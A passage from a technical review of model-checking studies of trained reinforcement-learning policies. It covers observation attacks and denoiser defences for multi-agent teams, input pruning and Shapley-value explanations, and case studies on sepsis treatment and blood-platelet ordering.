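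| Trains | Not all arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Trains | Collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trains | Delay | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Trains | Train 2 arrives before train 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Philosophers | Run ends | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attack changes five of the ten probabilities, and the denoisers bring four of those back to their original values. In the job shop, the attack mostly changes how the team fails. It makes bankruptcy 25 times as likely but hardly changes the share of unfinished jobs, so a tester who measured only completed jobs would barely notice it. Gross and colleagues did not aim for optimal policies, and this team fails 42% of the time even without an attack. An attack can reduce a stronger team's performance much more. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026), a single gradient-sign step cut the success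 rate of four path-finding agents from 95.8% to 2.5%.

The last row of the table is the paper's only evidence that a denoiser can damage clean observations. The philosophers carry on forever without denoisers, but with them the run always ends, even when nobody attacks. The model as described contains no chance events, so the probability can only be 0 or 1, and a single wrong decision may be enough to change it from one to the other.

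The training data may explain the failure. Gross and colleagues recorded only seven states for this team and added 9,993 artificial examples by shuffling the numbers in attacked observations. The numbers are hunger levels, so a shuffled observation looks like a real one in which a different philosopher is hungry. The paper doesn't specify the correct output for these examples. If the denoisers were trained to output the original observation, they learned to mix up the philosophers.

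Rounding each feature to the nearest whole number is a much simpler filter that would have passed the whole test. The features in these models are whole numbers and the attack shifts them by at most 0.1, so rounding would undo the attack completely and never change a clean reading, at least if the networks receive the features unscaled.

### Why a denoiser's accuracy is not enough

Suppose the robot near the edge gets a denoiser that turns a true reading of 1 into 2 and leaves 2 alone, so the robot always goes fast. Only one in six of its decisions takes place at distance 1, so the denoiser is correct 83% of the time, yet the probability of a fall rises from 0.0244 to 0.0476. A denoiser that turns 2 into 1 and leaves 1 alone is correct in only one decision out of eleven, but it makes the robot always careful, and the probability of a fall drops to 0.0110.

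Unlike accuracy, which counts all errors equally, the Markov chain includes the consequences of each error. Gross and colleagues argue for checking the whole system because denoisers make mistakes, but they give no direct evidence that rare errors in critical states caused the damage. They report only the range of the denoisers' losses, from 0.0005 to 0.2 · 10⁷ (the exponent may lack a minus sign), and not how many observations the denoisers restored wrongly or in which states.

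Better evidence comes from simulated walking robots. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) defended two policies for the same four-legged robot, Ant, against the same kind of attack. The denoisers had almost the same mean error, 0.022 and 0.023, but one policy kept 61% of the reward it earned without an attack and the other kept 98%. No one could have predicted this difference in reward from the denoisers' errors alone.

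Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, approximated the networks of a drone team with decision trees, which are easier to check, and looked at where the two disagreed. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of cases. The collision probability was 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks in simulation. A bound that treated every disagreement as a possible collision would be useless, because an error rate of 2.1% over 200 steps adds up to 4.2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells. Most occurred in crowded areas, and the probability of capturing all targets differed more, at 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks.

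These errors happened to fall in mostly harmless places. An attacker would try to cause them in the harmful ones.

### An attacker who knows the denoiser

The attack on the three teams uses the gradient of the policy network only, not the denoiser, and the denoiser was trained on this same attack. The four restored probabilities therefore come from conditions that strongly favour the defence.

An attacker who knows the denoiser can treat it and the policy as one network, π(D(o)), and follow that network's gradient. Xiong and colleagues tested such attacks on their defended robots. They also use a detector that activates the denoiser only when a reading looks abnormal, so the attacker has to fool the detector as well. The detector also limits the damage the denoiser does to clean observations. Without an attack, the defended robots kept at least 91% of their usual reward.

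In the worst case, the informed attack lowered the defended reward by a further 28%. In other cases the reward rose, once by 63%. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to random elements in the detector and the denoiser and to the difficulty of fooling everything at once. But an informed attacker can reuse the old attack, so the best informed attack must be at least as strong. The increases show that the search missed stronger attacks, and the 28% may also understate what is possible.

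With a written model, a checker could search for the worst case, as it does for a single policy. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, show that the attacker's problem remains an MDP even if the attack has to stay hidden. For a defended team, each agent has a set of actions that some allowed false reading o′ can trigger:

Ωᵢ(s) = { πᵢ(Dᵢ(o′)) : o′ differs from Oᵢ(s) by at most α in each feature }

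The attacker picks one action from each agent's set, and Storm computes the highest probability over all such choices. This would cover every attacker within the bound, including one who knows the denoisers and coordinates false readings across the whole team.

COOL-MC could not try every false reading, because an attack of size 0.1 can produce any value within 0.1 of the true reading. The tool would need a way to compute which actions a whole range of inputs can trigger. The number of joint actions could also grow very large. Eighteen philosophers with two possible actions each have 262,144 joint actions in a single state.

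Stronger filtering can also introduce errors. Some newer denoisers for image classifiers add random noise to drown out the attack and then reconstruct the image. *NADD* (2026) explains that adding more noise removes more of the attack but makes the reconstruction more likely to show something other than what was in the original image.

### How many agents the method can handle

The job shop's full MDP has 10,331,493 states and about two billion transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it after 22 minutes. The induced chains have 9,241 to 11,871 states, depending on the query, and COOL-MC handled each in 84 to 141 minutes. For the trains and the philosophers, the chains have at most 13 states and took no more than 8 seconds. These figures are for teams without an attack or a denoiser, and the paper gives none for the other chains.

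The job shop took up to about 0.7 seconds per state, compared with about 0.003 for the single-agent collision grid in the 2022 paper, though that ran on a different computer. The difference probably comes mainly from the joint actions, because COOL-MC runs its callback function once for every joint action available in a state. That is up to 81 calls for four machines with three options each, and 2ⁿ calls for n philosophers. Storm alone ran out of memory with 11 philosophers. COOL-MC handled 18, but the model with 19 was too large to read in. Gross and colleagues suggest a better way of building the chain, which could save much of this time because the joint policy itself needs only n network queries per state.

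The number of joint actions doesn't grow this way if the agents take turns. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, checked systems with over 100 agents, compared with 23 for plain model checking. The time per query still grew with the number of agents, and the check of a full Pokémon battle had not finished after 24 hours.

For agents that act simultaneously, Farooq and Iqbal check two drones at a time and replace the others with a statistical model of their behaviour. The probability of any collision is at most the sum of the collision probabilities for all pairs. For seven drones there are 21 pairs, and the sum is 0.41%, close to the 0.38% found in simulation. The check took almost four hours. However, they estimate that errors in the statistical model could add as much as 1.68 percentage points to the sum in the worst case. They write that the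 total would still be well below their 1% limit, but it would be 2.09%.

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) uses testing instead of model checking. The method compares the agents' estimates of future reward at the start of each case and runs only the cases in which the estimates differ strongly. The comparison takes one query per network and no simulation. In a task with two separately trained agents, 22% of the failed runs began with a strong difference, compared with about 10% of all runs. In another 59% of the failed runs the difference appeared only later, and in 18% it never appeared, so the method would have missed most of the failures.

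## Removing one input at a time

A denoiser tries to repair a false input. If the policy doesn't need that input, the operator could disconnect it instead, and an attacker would have one less way in. In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) cut an input out of the network and check the policy again. They call their method VERINTER, for "verify and interpret".

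### Cutting a column of weights

In a typical network, each neuron in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes on the sum if it is positive. For neuron j and features f₁ to f_d, the output is

hⱼ = max(0, Wⱼ₁ · f₁ + … + Wⱼ_d · f_d + bⱼ)

The weights on feature fᵢ form column i of the weight matrix W. Feature pruning sets this column to zero, so Wⱼᵢ = 0 for every neuron j. The rest of the network stays the same, with no retraining.

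VERINTER then rebuilds the Markov chain, as it does for any altered observation, and compares the probability of the event before and after removing the feature. If the probability is unchanged, Gross and Spieker conclude that the feature does not influence this aspect of safety.

An input adds nothing to the sum if either its value or its weight is 0, so setting a feature's column of weights to zero has the same effect as keeping the weights and always giving the network a 0 for that feature. Feature pruning is therefore a form of feature remapping, and it models a failed sensor that always reads 0.

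### Pruning single connections

Engineers usually prune networks to make them smaller, and Gross and Spieker also applied two such methods to the taxi. L₁-pruning removes a chosen share of a layer's weights, starting with those closest to zero. Random pruning removes the same share but picks the weights at random. Neither method targets a particular input. With ten features, feature pruning removes a tenth of the first-layer weights, all from one input, while l₁-pruning could remove 40% and still leave every input connected.

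For three events in the taxi environment, l₁-pruning could remove more first-layer weights than random pruning before safety declined. Gross and Spieker explain that random pruning ignores the size of the weights, so it soon removes a crucial connection. But a weight's size is only a rough guide to its importance, because a weight on the fuel level, which goes up to 10, can change a neuron's weighted sum ten times as much as an equal weight on a yes/no flag.

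They also pruned the other layers and found none that consistently mattered most. The probability of finishing two jobs rose slightly when about 42% of the first layer was pruned, and they take this as a sign that pruning can improve safety. But they give this probability as 1 for the unpruned taxi policy. If the curve is for the same policy, pruning can't have improved on the original, and the rise must be a partial recovery from damage done by lighter pruning.

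### Five environments, one feature each

Gross and Spieker then removed one feature in each of five environments:

| Environment | Event | Removed feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Finishes two jobs | Passenger's x location | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | Crosses the road | One pixel | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Crazy Climber | No fall | One pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | No collision within 100 steps | Agent's x position | 0.68 | 0.25 |
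| Stock market | No bankruptcy | Selling price | 1 | 1 |

Only the agent's x position clearly matters. Without it, the agent acts as if it were always in column 0, at the edge of the grid, and its risk of a collision rises from 0.32 to 0.75. The row for Crazy Climber is probably mislabelled. Gross and Spieker write that this policy avoids falls, so the 0 is likely the probability of a fall.

The paper doesn't explain its choice of features. The taxi has nine others, any of which might be essential, so we can't tell from the table how much these policies depend on their inputs overall.

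A policy may be safe without an input and still be unsafe when that input is false. The stock market result looks reassuring, but in the earlier study of attacks, false selling prices that were off by at most 1 raised the probability of bankruptcy by up to 0.81. The two studies may have used different networks, but both results could hold for the same one, since a constant price of 0 might just make the trader cautious, while an attacker can pick the most harmful price at every step.

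### The choice of replacement value

The robot near the edge goes fast if the score 10 · d − 15 is positive, where d is its distance from the edge. Pruning d leaves a score of −15, so the robot is always careful, and its probability of falling drops from 0.0244 to 0.0110. By this test, the distance sensor makes the robot less safe. If we instead fix d at 2, the robot always goes fast and falls with probability 0.0476, so the sensor seems to protect it.

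Constants are not the only option. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) also lists methods that draw the missing value at random, either uniformly or according to how often each value occurs. With a fresh draw at every step, the results for the robot are:

| Reading in place of the true distance | Probability of a fall | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (feature pruning) | 0.0110 | −0.0134 |
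| Always 2 | 0.0476 | +0.0232 |
| 1 or 2, equally likely | 0.0258 | +0.0014 |
| 1 or 2, as often as the robot normally acts there (one in six and five in six) | 0.0395 | +0.0151 |

Depending on the row, the sensor more than doubles the risk, hardly affects it, or cuts it by up to half.

Changing how the sensor expresses the distance can reverse the result. Suppose it reports the distance to the goal, g = 3 − d, and the network computes 15 − 10 · g. The robot has the same information and makes the same decisions as before. But pruning g leaves a score of +15, so the robot always goes fast, and its risk rises to 0.0476 instead of falling to 0.0110.

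Pruning correctly models a sensor that fails by reading 0. It is much less suited to measuring how much the policy benefits from knowing a feature, because the network doesn't treat a 0 as "unknown". *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) makes the same objection to any fixed placeholder, because an agent has no reason to treat it as missing information unless its training included such cases.

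### Inputs the network has never seen

At distance 0 the robot has already fallen, so the network was never trained to choose a speed at that reading. A network with the score 20 · |d − 1| − 10 also chooses to go carefully at 1 and fast at 2, but its score at 0 is positive, so after pruning the robot always goes fast. The two networks choose the same speed at every distance where the robot can still move, yet pruning makes one safer and the other more dangerous.

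A replacement value can also be normal by itself but impossible in combination with the other features. If the taxi passenger's x location is replaced with 0 and the y location is unchanged, the result may be a place where no passenger ever waits. Methods that shuffle a feature's values across a dataset have the same problem. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of children who are retired. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), these methods give misleading results when the features are correlated and the model is flexible, because the model has to extrapolate to the shuffled data.

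### Inputs that carry the same information

Correlated features cause trouble even when every reading is realistic. Give the robot two identical distance sensors, a and b, and consider two networks:

- The first computes 10 · max(a, b) − 15. Pruning either sensor changes nothing, because the other one still supplies the distance.
- The second computes 5 · a + 5 · b − 15. Pruning either sensor leaves a score of at most −5, so the robot is always careful.

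As long as both sensors work, the networks make identical decisions. In the first network, each sensor appears irrelevant when tested separately, but removing both would change the robot's behavior.

The taxi may be an example of this. New passengers appear only at certain predefined locations. If no two of these share a row, the policy can work out where the passenger is from the y location alone, and removing the x location has little effect on its performance. Pruning features in groups would reveal such overlaps, but ten features form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups in all.

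### When the pruned policy picks an unavailable action

A network given unfamiliar inputs may choose an action that is unavailable in the model. COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, and this substitution can determine the result.

Suppose the robot's network has a third output, "stop", which it chooses whenever it reads 0. After pruning, it chooses "stop" everywhere. But "stop" is not available at distances 1 and 2, so COOL-MC replaces it with "careful", which comes before "fast" in the alphabet. The probability of a fall is then 0.0110. If the modeller had named the careful action "slow", "fast" would come first and the probability would be 0.0476, more than four times as high, even though the network and the effect of each action would be the same.

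The *MC PIA* documentation advises modellers to make all actions available in every state if they can. The taxi model from the 2022 paper probably doesn't do this everywhere. It has six actions but only 4.6 transitions per state on average, so some states must lack some actions (possibly only states where the run is over). A taxi that doesn't know the passenger's column might try to pick someone up in the wrong place. If the model forbids this, the rule makes the taxi do something else, which could free it from a spot where it would otherwise stay forever. Gross and Spieker don't report how often the rule applied.

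A modeller could check whether the override rule played a part by labelling the states in which COOL-MC overrides the network and computing the probability of ever reaching one. If this probability is 0, the rule played no part. Beechey and colleagues instead set the probabilities of unavailable actions to zero and scale up the others, so the names of the actions don't matter.

### Shapley values

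The best-known remedy for overlapping inputs is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among its participants. Let v(C) be the outcome when the policy has access to only the features in the set C. If features are added one at a time, starting from none, adding feature i changes the outcome by v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C), where C is the set of features added before it. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of this change over all possible orders.

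Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their different sizes.

Many researchers have applied SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, to trained policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how they calculate each feature's effect on the action in every state of a run. But a feature can affect the action without affecting the outcome. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of a road sign that determines whether a car turns left or right but contributes nothing to performance, because both routes are equally short.

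Their own method therefore lets v(C) be the expected reward. When features are missing, the policy averages over the states that match the known features, weighted by how often it normally visits them, so the network never receives an impossible input. In the version that removes features in every state, the robot's sensor corresponds to the last row of the table of replacements. If v(C) is instead the probability of a fall, the sensor's Shapley value is −0.0151, so knowing the distance lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points. Two identical sensors each get half of this, −0.0076, whichever of the two networks the robot uses.

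This method can give a nonzero value to an input that the network doesn't use. If sensor b were not connected to the network, it would still get −0.0076, because anyone who knew b could work out what the robot would do. Beechey and colleagues discuss an alternative that draws the missing values independently of the known ones. This gives an unused input a value of zero, but it brings back impossible combinations of values, so they prefer the first approach. Pruning is more useful to an owner deciding which sensor to unplug, because it correctly shows that disconnecting b has no effect.

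An input can also make a policy perform worse. In a taxi environment similar to Gross's, the 2023 paper found that giving the policy the destination reduces performance before the taxi has picked up its passenger. A policy that receives the destination but not the passenger's location tends to drive to the destination too early.

Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require v(C) for every set of features. The taxi's ten features have 1,024 subsets. In the 2022 paper, COOL-MC took about 4.8 seconds to build the chain for the taxi, so 1,024 chains of that size would take less than an hour and a half, but the averaged policies choose their actions at random, which makes their chains larger. The 47 measurements in the sepsis model have about 141 trillion subsets. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks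 to estimate the values instead, but this loses the precision that is the main reason for using a model checker.

Researchers have combined Shapley values with model checking for other purposes. *Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) measures how important a component is by giving an adversary control of it, alone or together with other components, and testing whether the system still meets its specification. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) surveys several such methods, including one for continuously varying parameters, and *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) divides responsibility for a particular run among the system's states. None of these works concerns the inputs of a trained policy, and nobody seems to have published a method that applies Shapley values and model checking to them.

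The missing step is small for models with few features. Beechey and colleagues explain expected reward and leave other outcomes to future work. But the probability of an event is an expected reward if the agent earns 1 the first time the event happens and nothing otherwise, without discounting. COOL-MC can already check policies that choose actions at random, so Storm could compute v(C) for each subset C of the taxi's features.

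## Sepsis treatment: an optimal policy that leans on one input

Gross trained a sepsis treatment policy with 47 inputs, far too many to compute exact Shapley values. He instead ranked the inputs using feature pruning and permutation importance, which require less computation. Both methods ranked the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours first. The policy achieves the highest possible survival rate, but Gross concludes that it mostly follows earlier doses rather than the patient's condition. His results have other possible explanations, some of which are easy to test.

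### A model built from patient records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust both as the patient's condition changes. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turns this task into an MDP for comparing learning algorithms, using the records of about 17,000 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012.

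They cut each stay into blocks of four hours and described the patient in each block by 47 features, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory values and fluid intake. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar descriptions. Each group became a state, whose 47 features are the group's averages. The finished model has 716 states. In the code of econirl, a software package that includes the model, three of these are reserved for death, survival and the end of the run, which leaves 713 for patients, although Gross describes all 716 as patient conditions. Gross added an initial state, from which patients enter the other states as often as they did in the records.

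An action combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, so there are 25. The transition probabilities come from counting:

Tr(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

C(s, a) is the number of times doctors chose treatment a in state s, and C(s, a, s′) is how many of those times the patient was in state s′ four hours later. Choudhary and colleagues discard a treatment in any state where it occurs 20 times or fewer. If a policy picks a discarded treatment, their model behaves as if the policy had picked one of the remaining treatments at random.

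When they lowered the threshold to 5, the best possible survival rate rose from 0.88 to 0.96, although only 77% of the patients in the records survived. They suspect that policies exploit rare treatments that happened to turn out well. A threshold of 20 reduces this problem but can't remove it. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.8, an estimate from 25 cases is typically off by 0.08, and an optimal policy favours treatments whose estimates are too optimistic. Even the 0.88 is therefore probably higher than the same decisions would achieve with real patients.

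Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the model to guide medical practice, partly because doctors should change a vasopressor dose gradually, while a policy that sees only the current state may change it abruptly.

### The limits for every policy

Gross used Storm to compute the minimum and maximum probability of three events over all possible policies:

| Event | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
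| The patient survives | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| The patient survives without ever having a high SOFA score | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| The patient has a high SOFA score and high lactate at the same time | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |

The SOFA score measures organ failure, and "high" means in the top quarter of values. High blood lactate is a sign of metabolic distress.

The choice of treatment can thus change survival by up to 24 percentage points. Most of that range lies below the survival rate for doctors' own decisions, which Choudhary and colleagues estimate at 0.78. Choosing treatments at random also gives 0.78. They attribute this to the records containing few poor decisions and the model allowing only treatments that doctors used fairly often.

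Gross calls severe organ dysfunction largely unavoidable because no policy can reduce the probability of a high SOFA score below 0.4428. But this figure includes patients who already have a high score when they arrive, before any treatment begins.

He also finds that under any policy, at least 5.04% of patients die without ever having a high score. The policy that reaches this minimum is chosen only to minimise this number, and it could do so by letting patients develop organ failure before they die. Under the policy that best avoids high scores, 55.72% of patients never have one. At most 46.67% of patients can survive without a high score, so at least 9.05% die without one under this policy.

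### Copying the optimal policy

Along with the maximum, Storm returns a policy that achieves it, as a table with one treatment for each state number. Gross trained a network to reproduce this table from the 47 features, a method called behavioural cloning. He then continued training it with reinforcement learning on 25,000 simulated patients. During this stage, a filter called a shield checked each treatment the network proposed and replaced any that was not optimal with a randomly chosen optimal one before it took effect.

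The trained network's survival probability is 0.8751, equal to the maximum. (The shield must have been off during this check, or at least during the later pruning tests, since it would have corrected any mistake that a missing input caused.)

The network's task was fairly easy because it only had to learn treatments for 713 fixed sets of values. Its four layers of 512 neurons give it about 800,000 weights, enough to memorise them. The second stage of training probably added little. Under the shield, every simulated patient gets optimal care whatever the network proposes, so the reward hardly distinguishes good proposals from bad ones.

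Gross trained a network even though Storm had already found an optimal policy, because a network that works with measurements might also handle patients who match none of the 713 groups. If the network relies too heavily on one input, it may fail on those patients.

In the chain, the policy gives no treatment in 32.4% of states, and 21.6% of all patients survive without ever receiving any. Just over half of patients get the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors at some point, and about 10% get the maximum dose of both.

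### Labelling states by their most important feature

To measure the permutation importance of a feature, we shuffle its values across the observations, leave all other features alone, and count how often the policy's action changes. For a single state s, this can be written as

Iᵢ(s) = share of states s′ for which π(O(s) with fᵢ taken from O(s′)) ≠ π(O(s))

Suppose the robot near the edge also has a thermometer that always reads 15 degrees at distance 1 and 20 degrees at distance 2. A network that ignores the distance and chooses the fast action only above 17 degrees makes the same decisions as the original policy, so the robot still falls with probability 0.0244. Swapping the two temperatures changes the action in both states, while swapping the two distances changes neither action. Temperature is therefore the most important feature in both states, and distance has an importance of 0.

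COOL-MC can compute this ranking while it builds the chain and label each state with its top-ranked feature. Queries can then use these labels like any others. For the robot, P=?(◇ imp_temperature) is the probability of ever reaching a state where temperature ranks first, and it equals 1.

Labels are necessary because the sepsis states appear in Storm only as numbers. Gross explains that writing all 47 features into the model would produce files of several gigabytes, which model checkers cannot load. The label for a high SOFA score works the same way.

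The sepsis policy relies most on input_4hourly, the fluid dose over four hours. Pruning this feature lowers survival more than pruning any other. It also ranks first for permutation importance in 93.4% of states, and patients reach one of these states with probability 1.0.

The last figure adds little to the one before it. According to Choudhary and colleagues, a patient under an optimal policy spends about 11 steps in the model. Anyone who passes through that many states will almost certainly meet a label that 93.4% of them carry. If the artificial initial state has the label too, the probability is 1 automatically. A more informative query would be

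P=?((start ∨ imp_input_4hourly) U (survived ∨ died))

This is the probability that the fluid dose ranks first at every step of a patient's stay.

### Most important does not mean only

Gross suggests that the policy may have learned a simple rule, such as continuing or adjusting the last dose. The two methods support this with different measurements, since pruning shows the effect on survival and permutation shows the effect on individual decisions. But both methods replace the fluid dose and leave the other 46 features unchanged, so the network receives inputs describing patients who don't exist in the model. An input that strongly influences the network's calculations would probably come first in both rankings, whatever role it plays for real patients.

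The fact that earlier doses rank first also doesn't establish Gross's claim that the policy relies almost entirely on them, because the ranking doesn't show how much the other inputs matter. A feature that changes the decision in 30% of shuffles would rank first even if each of the other 46 changed it in 20%.

A direct test of the stronger claim would be to give the policy the correct fluid dose, set the other 46 features to their averages, and measure survival again. If survival stays near 0.8751, the fluid dose is nearly all the policy needs. If it drops to about 0.78, then without the other measurements the policy does no better than random treatment.

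### Telling the states apart

The network of the robot with the thermometer uses only the temperature, not the robot's distance from the edge. But each distance has exactly one temperature, so the robot is careful exactly where it should be.

The sepsis model has the same structure, because every state has one fixed set of 47 values. To choose the right treatment, the network only has to recognise the state, and a feature that differs widely between states makes that easy. A policy can therefore depend heavily on the fluid dose and still choose the right treatment for every condition in the model. Gross notes that dosing history and condition are correlated by construction.

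Units could also distort both rankings. A fluid dose can reach thousands of millilitres, while blood pH varies by about one unit, so in the original units even a small weight would give the fluid dose a large influence. Choudhary and colleagues publish normalised state averages, which put the features on comparable scales, but Gross doesn't specify whether he used them.

However, units alone are unlikely to explain the result. The script *sepsis_cohort.py*, a Python version of the data processing that Choudhary and colleagues cite, records age in days. Without normalisation, age would vary by many thousands, so it should have been a strong candidate for first place.

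The units also determine what the 0 in the pruning test means. In millilitres, 0 means the patient received no fluid, while in normalised data it usually means an average dose.

### Which four hours?

Gross describes the feature as the fluid given in the previous four-hour window. The processing script computes it over the same four hours as the average vital signs. The script doesn't define the actions, but *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another sepsis dataset from MIMIC-III in which the measurements in a window form the state and the treatments in the same window define the action.

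If the ICU-Sepsis model works this way too, the feature describes the doctors' current decision, the same one the policy is supposed to make. The clustering would have grouped patients with similar fluid doses together, and only a few fluid levels per state would have passed the threshold of 20 cases. The fluid dose would then indicate which treatments the model allows, so any good policy would have reason to use it.

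Gross's figures are compatible with this. He assumes that all 25 actions are available in every state, but the full MDP has only 3.2 times as many transitions as the policy's chain, which contains one action per state. This suggests that his version of the model has roughly three treatments per state. Doctors who usually continue the previous dose would produce a similar pattern, so we can't tell from the count which window the feature covers. If the other treatments are missing, COOL-MC uses its alphabetical rule to choose a replacement whenever the pruned network picks one of them, and part of the drop in survival could come from this rule.

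Choudhary and colleagues publish both the feature averages and the list of allowed treatments for every state. Anyone could compare the two to see whether the fluid dose matches the treatments in the same state more closely than those one step earlier.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) took care to avoid this kind of overlap in their study of sepsis patients. When doctors gave a treatment in the middle of a time window, they moved all later measurements into the next window. They describe this step as rare in reinforcement learning but necessary.

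### Separating the dose from the condition

Relying on the fluid dose does no harm within the model, because the policy is optimal there, but it could if doses and patients' conditions are no longer related as they were in the records. Similarly, if a warm day keeps the robot's thermometer at 20 degrees everywhere, the effect is the same as that of a distance sensor stuck at 2, and the risk of a fall nearly doubles.

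For a sepsis policy, the link could change in a hospital with different habits. The policy itself could also change the link. In the model, the policy always receives as input the average dose that doctors gave to a group of patients. With a real patient, it would receive the dose it had just ordered, which may be very different.

A modified model could test this. Each patient state would get five versions, one for each fluid level the policy could have ordered last, for a total of 3,565 states. The patient's condition would change with the same probabilities as before, but the policy would receive its own last dose instead of the group's average. If survival stayed near 0.8751, the dependence on this input would be harmless in that setting. A clear drop would support Gross's concern, because the last dose affects the outcome in this model only through the patient's current condition.

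The last dose may well have such an influence in real patients. Lu and colleagues argue that sensible decisions require knowing which treatments came earlier. Vasopressors, for instance, can have serious long-term effects on the heart and blood vessels that don't show up in short-term measurements. A policy that uses past doses is therefore not necessarily flawed, and the modified model would test only whether this policy uses them badly.

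Gross examined only one network, so the ranking may partly reflect chance in its training. Lu and colleagues found that their trained policies were sensitive even to the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights. A developer could run the same comparison on several networks that reach 0.8751. If the fluid dose ranked first in all of them, the cause would probably be the ICU-Sepsis model or the optimal policy they copied. If the rankings differed, the developer could choose a network that depends less on this input without lowering survival in the model.

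## Blood-bank orders: different inputs matter for different risks

Gross ranked the sepsis policy's inputs by their effect on one outcome, survival. A blood bank has to balance two risks when it orders platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding. If it orders too few, it may have none left for a patient, but platelets keep for only about five days, so it has to throw some away if it orders too many. In his study of platelet orders, Gross removed the policy's inputs one at a time, computed a probability for each risk, and found that the inputs ranked very differently for the two risks.

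### A store with five ages of stock

The model represents a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. The bank can store up to 30 units, and demand averages 36 units a week. The policy receives eight features: the weekday, five stock levels, the pending order and a flag for the phase of the day. The stock levels are x₁ to x₅, where xᵣ is the number of units that will keep for r more days.

Each day has two phases. In the decision phase, the policy orders 0 to 30 units, but stock and order together may not exceed 30, and there are no orders on weekends. In the demand phase, patients need a random number of units, with an average ranging from 1.75 on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. The bank hands out its oldest units first and discards any that expire. The order arrives the next morning as x₅. In training, the policy received a penalty of 5 for every unit of unmet demand and 1 for every expired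 unit.

The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, and the chain for running out has 5,209. Each decision state in the chain leads to exactly one demand state, so about half of the 5,209 states are demand states, where the policy makes no choice. The policy has no choice on weekends either, so it makes real choices in only 5 of the 14 steps in a week.

Within 200 steps, or 100 days, the store becomes empty with probability 2.9% and full with probability 1.05%. The lowest possible values are about 3 in 10 billion and zero. Each minimum is calculated without regard to the other risk, so a policy that never orders anything achieves the zero because it never fills the store. A simple ordering rule would be a fairer comparison. The work of Haijema, van Dijk and colleagues inspired the model, and their 2009 paper *Blood platelet production with breaks* describes nearly optimal rules that order up to a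 fixed stock level. At a Dutch blood bank, their approach reduced shortages from 1% to 0.1% and waste from 20% to 1%.

### What "empty" and "full" leave out

An order arrives the next morning, so the store can be empty in the morning only if the policy ordered nothing the day before. If the policy orders something every weekday, the store can be empty only on Sunday and Monday mornings. A shortage on a Wednesday doesn't count if a delivery arrives on Thursday, however many patients go without platelets.

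Suppose a blood bank starts every Saturday with 13 units. Weekend demand averages 5 units and has a 0.2% chance of using up all 13. Over 14 weekends, this adds up to 2.8%, almost the same as the trained policy's risk. But the 13 units also have to last through Monday, because Monday's order arrives on Tuesday. Demand over the three days has a 27% chance of exceeding 13 units, so at least one shortage is almost certain over 14 weekends.

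Gross doesn't report how often the trained policy leaves demand unmet. The policy's best average penalty in training was 47.13 per 200 steps, so it could have left up to 9.4 units of demand unmet on average over those steps.

"Full" is an equally poor measure of waste. The store is full in the morning only if the previous day's order brought the stock to exactly 30, no patient needed platelets that day and no unit expired. Days without demand are most likely on Tuesdays and Thursdays, but even then the probability is only 0.7%. No units are wasted on the day before the store first becomes full, although Gross calls a full store "potential wastage".

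He also uses the query P=?(stock ≥ 5 U≤200 empty) to measure how often the store empties without warning. The result is 0.015, about half of the 2.9%. He concludes that the other half of the stockouts follow a gradual decline, which would give staff time to react. But the formula requires the stock to have stayed at 5 or more since the start of the run. If the stock dips to 4 in the first week, recovers, and then drops suddenly to zero in the tenth week, the run falls in the half he treats as gradual. The true share of sudden stockouts is therefore at least half.

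### Two risks, two rankings

Gross reports the effects of feature pruning as relative changes, which correspond to these probabilities:

| Removed input | Store empty within 200 steps | Store full within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.029 | 0.0105 |
| x₅ (delivered this morning) | 0.333 (+1,048%) | 0.0102 (−3%) |
| x₄ | 0.285 (+883%) | 0.0128 (+22%) |
| x₂ | 0.020 to 0.029 | 0.0118 (+12%) |
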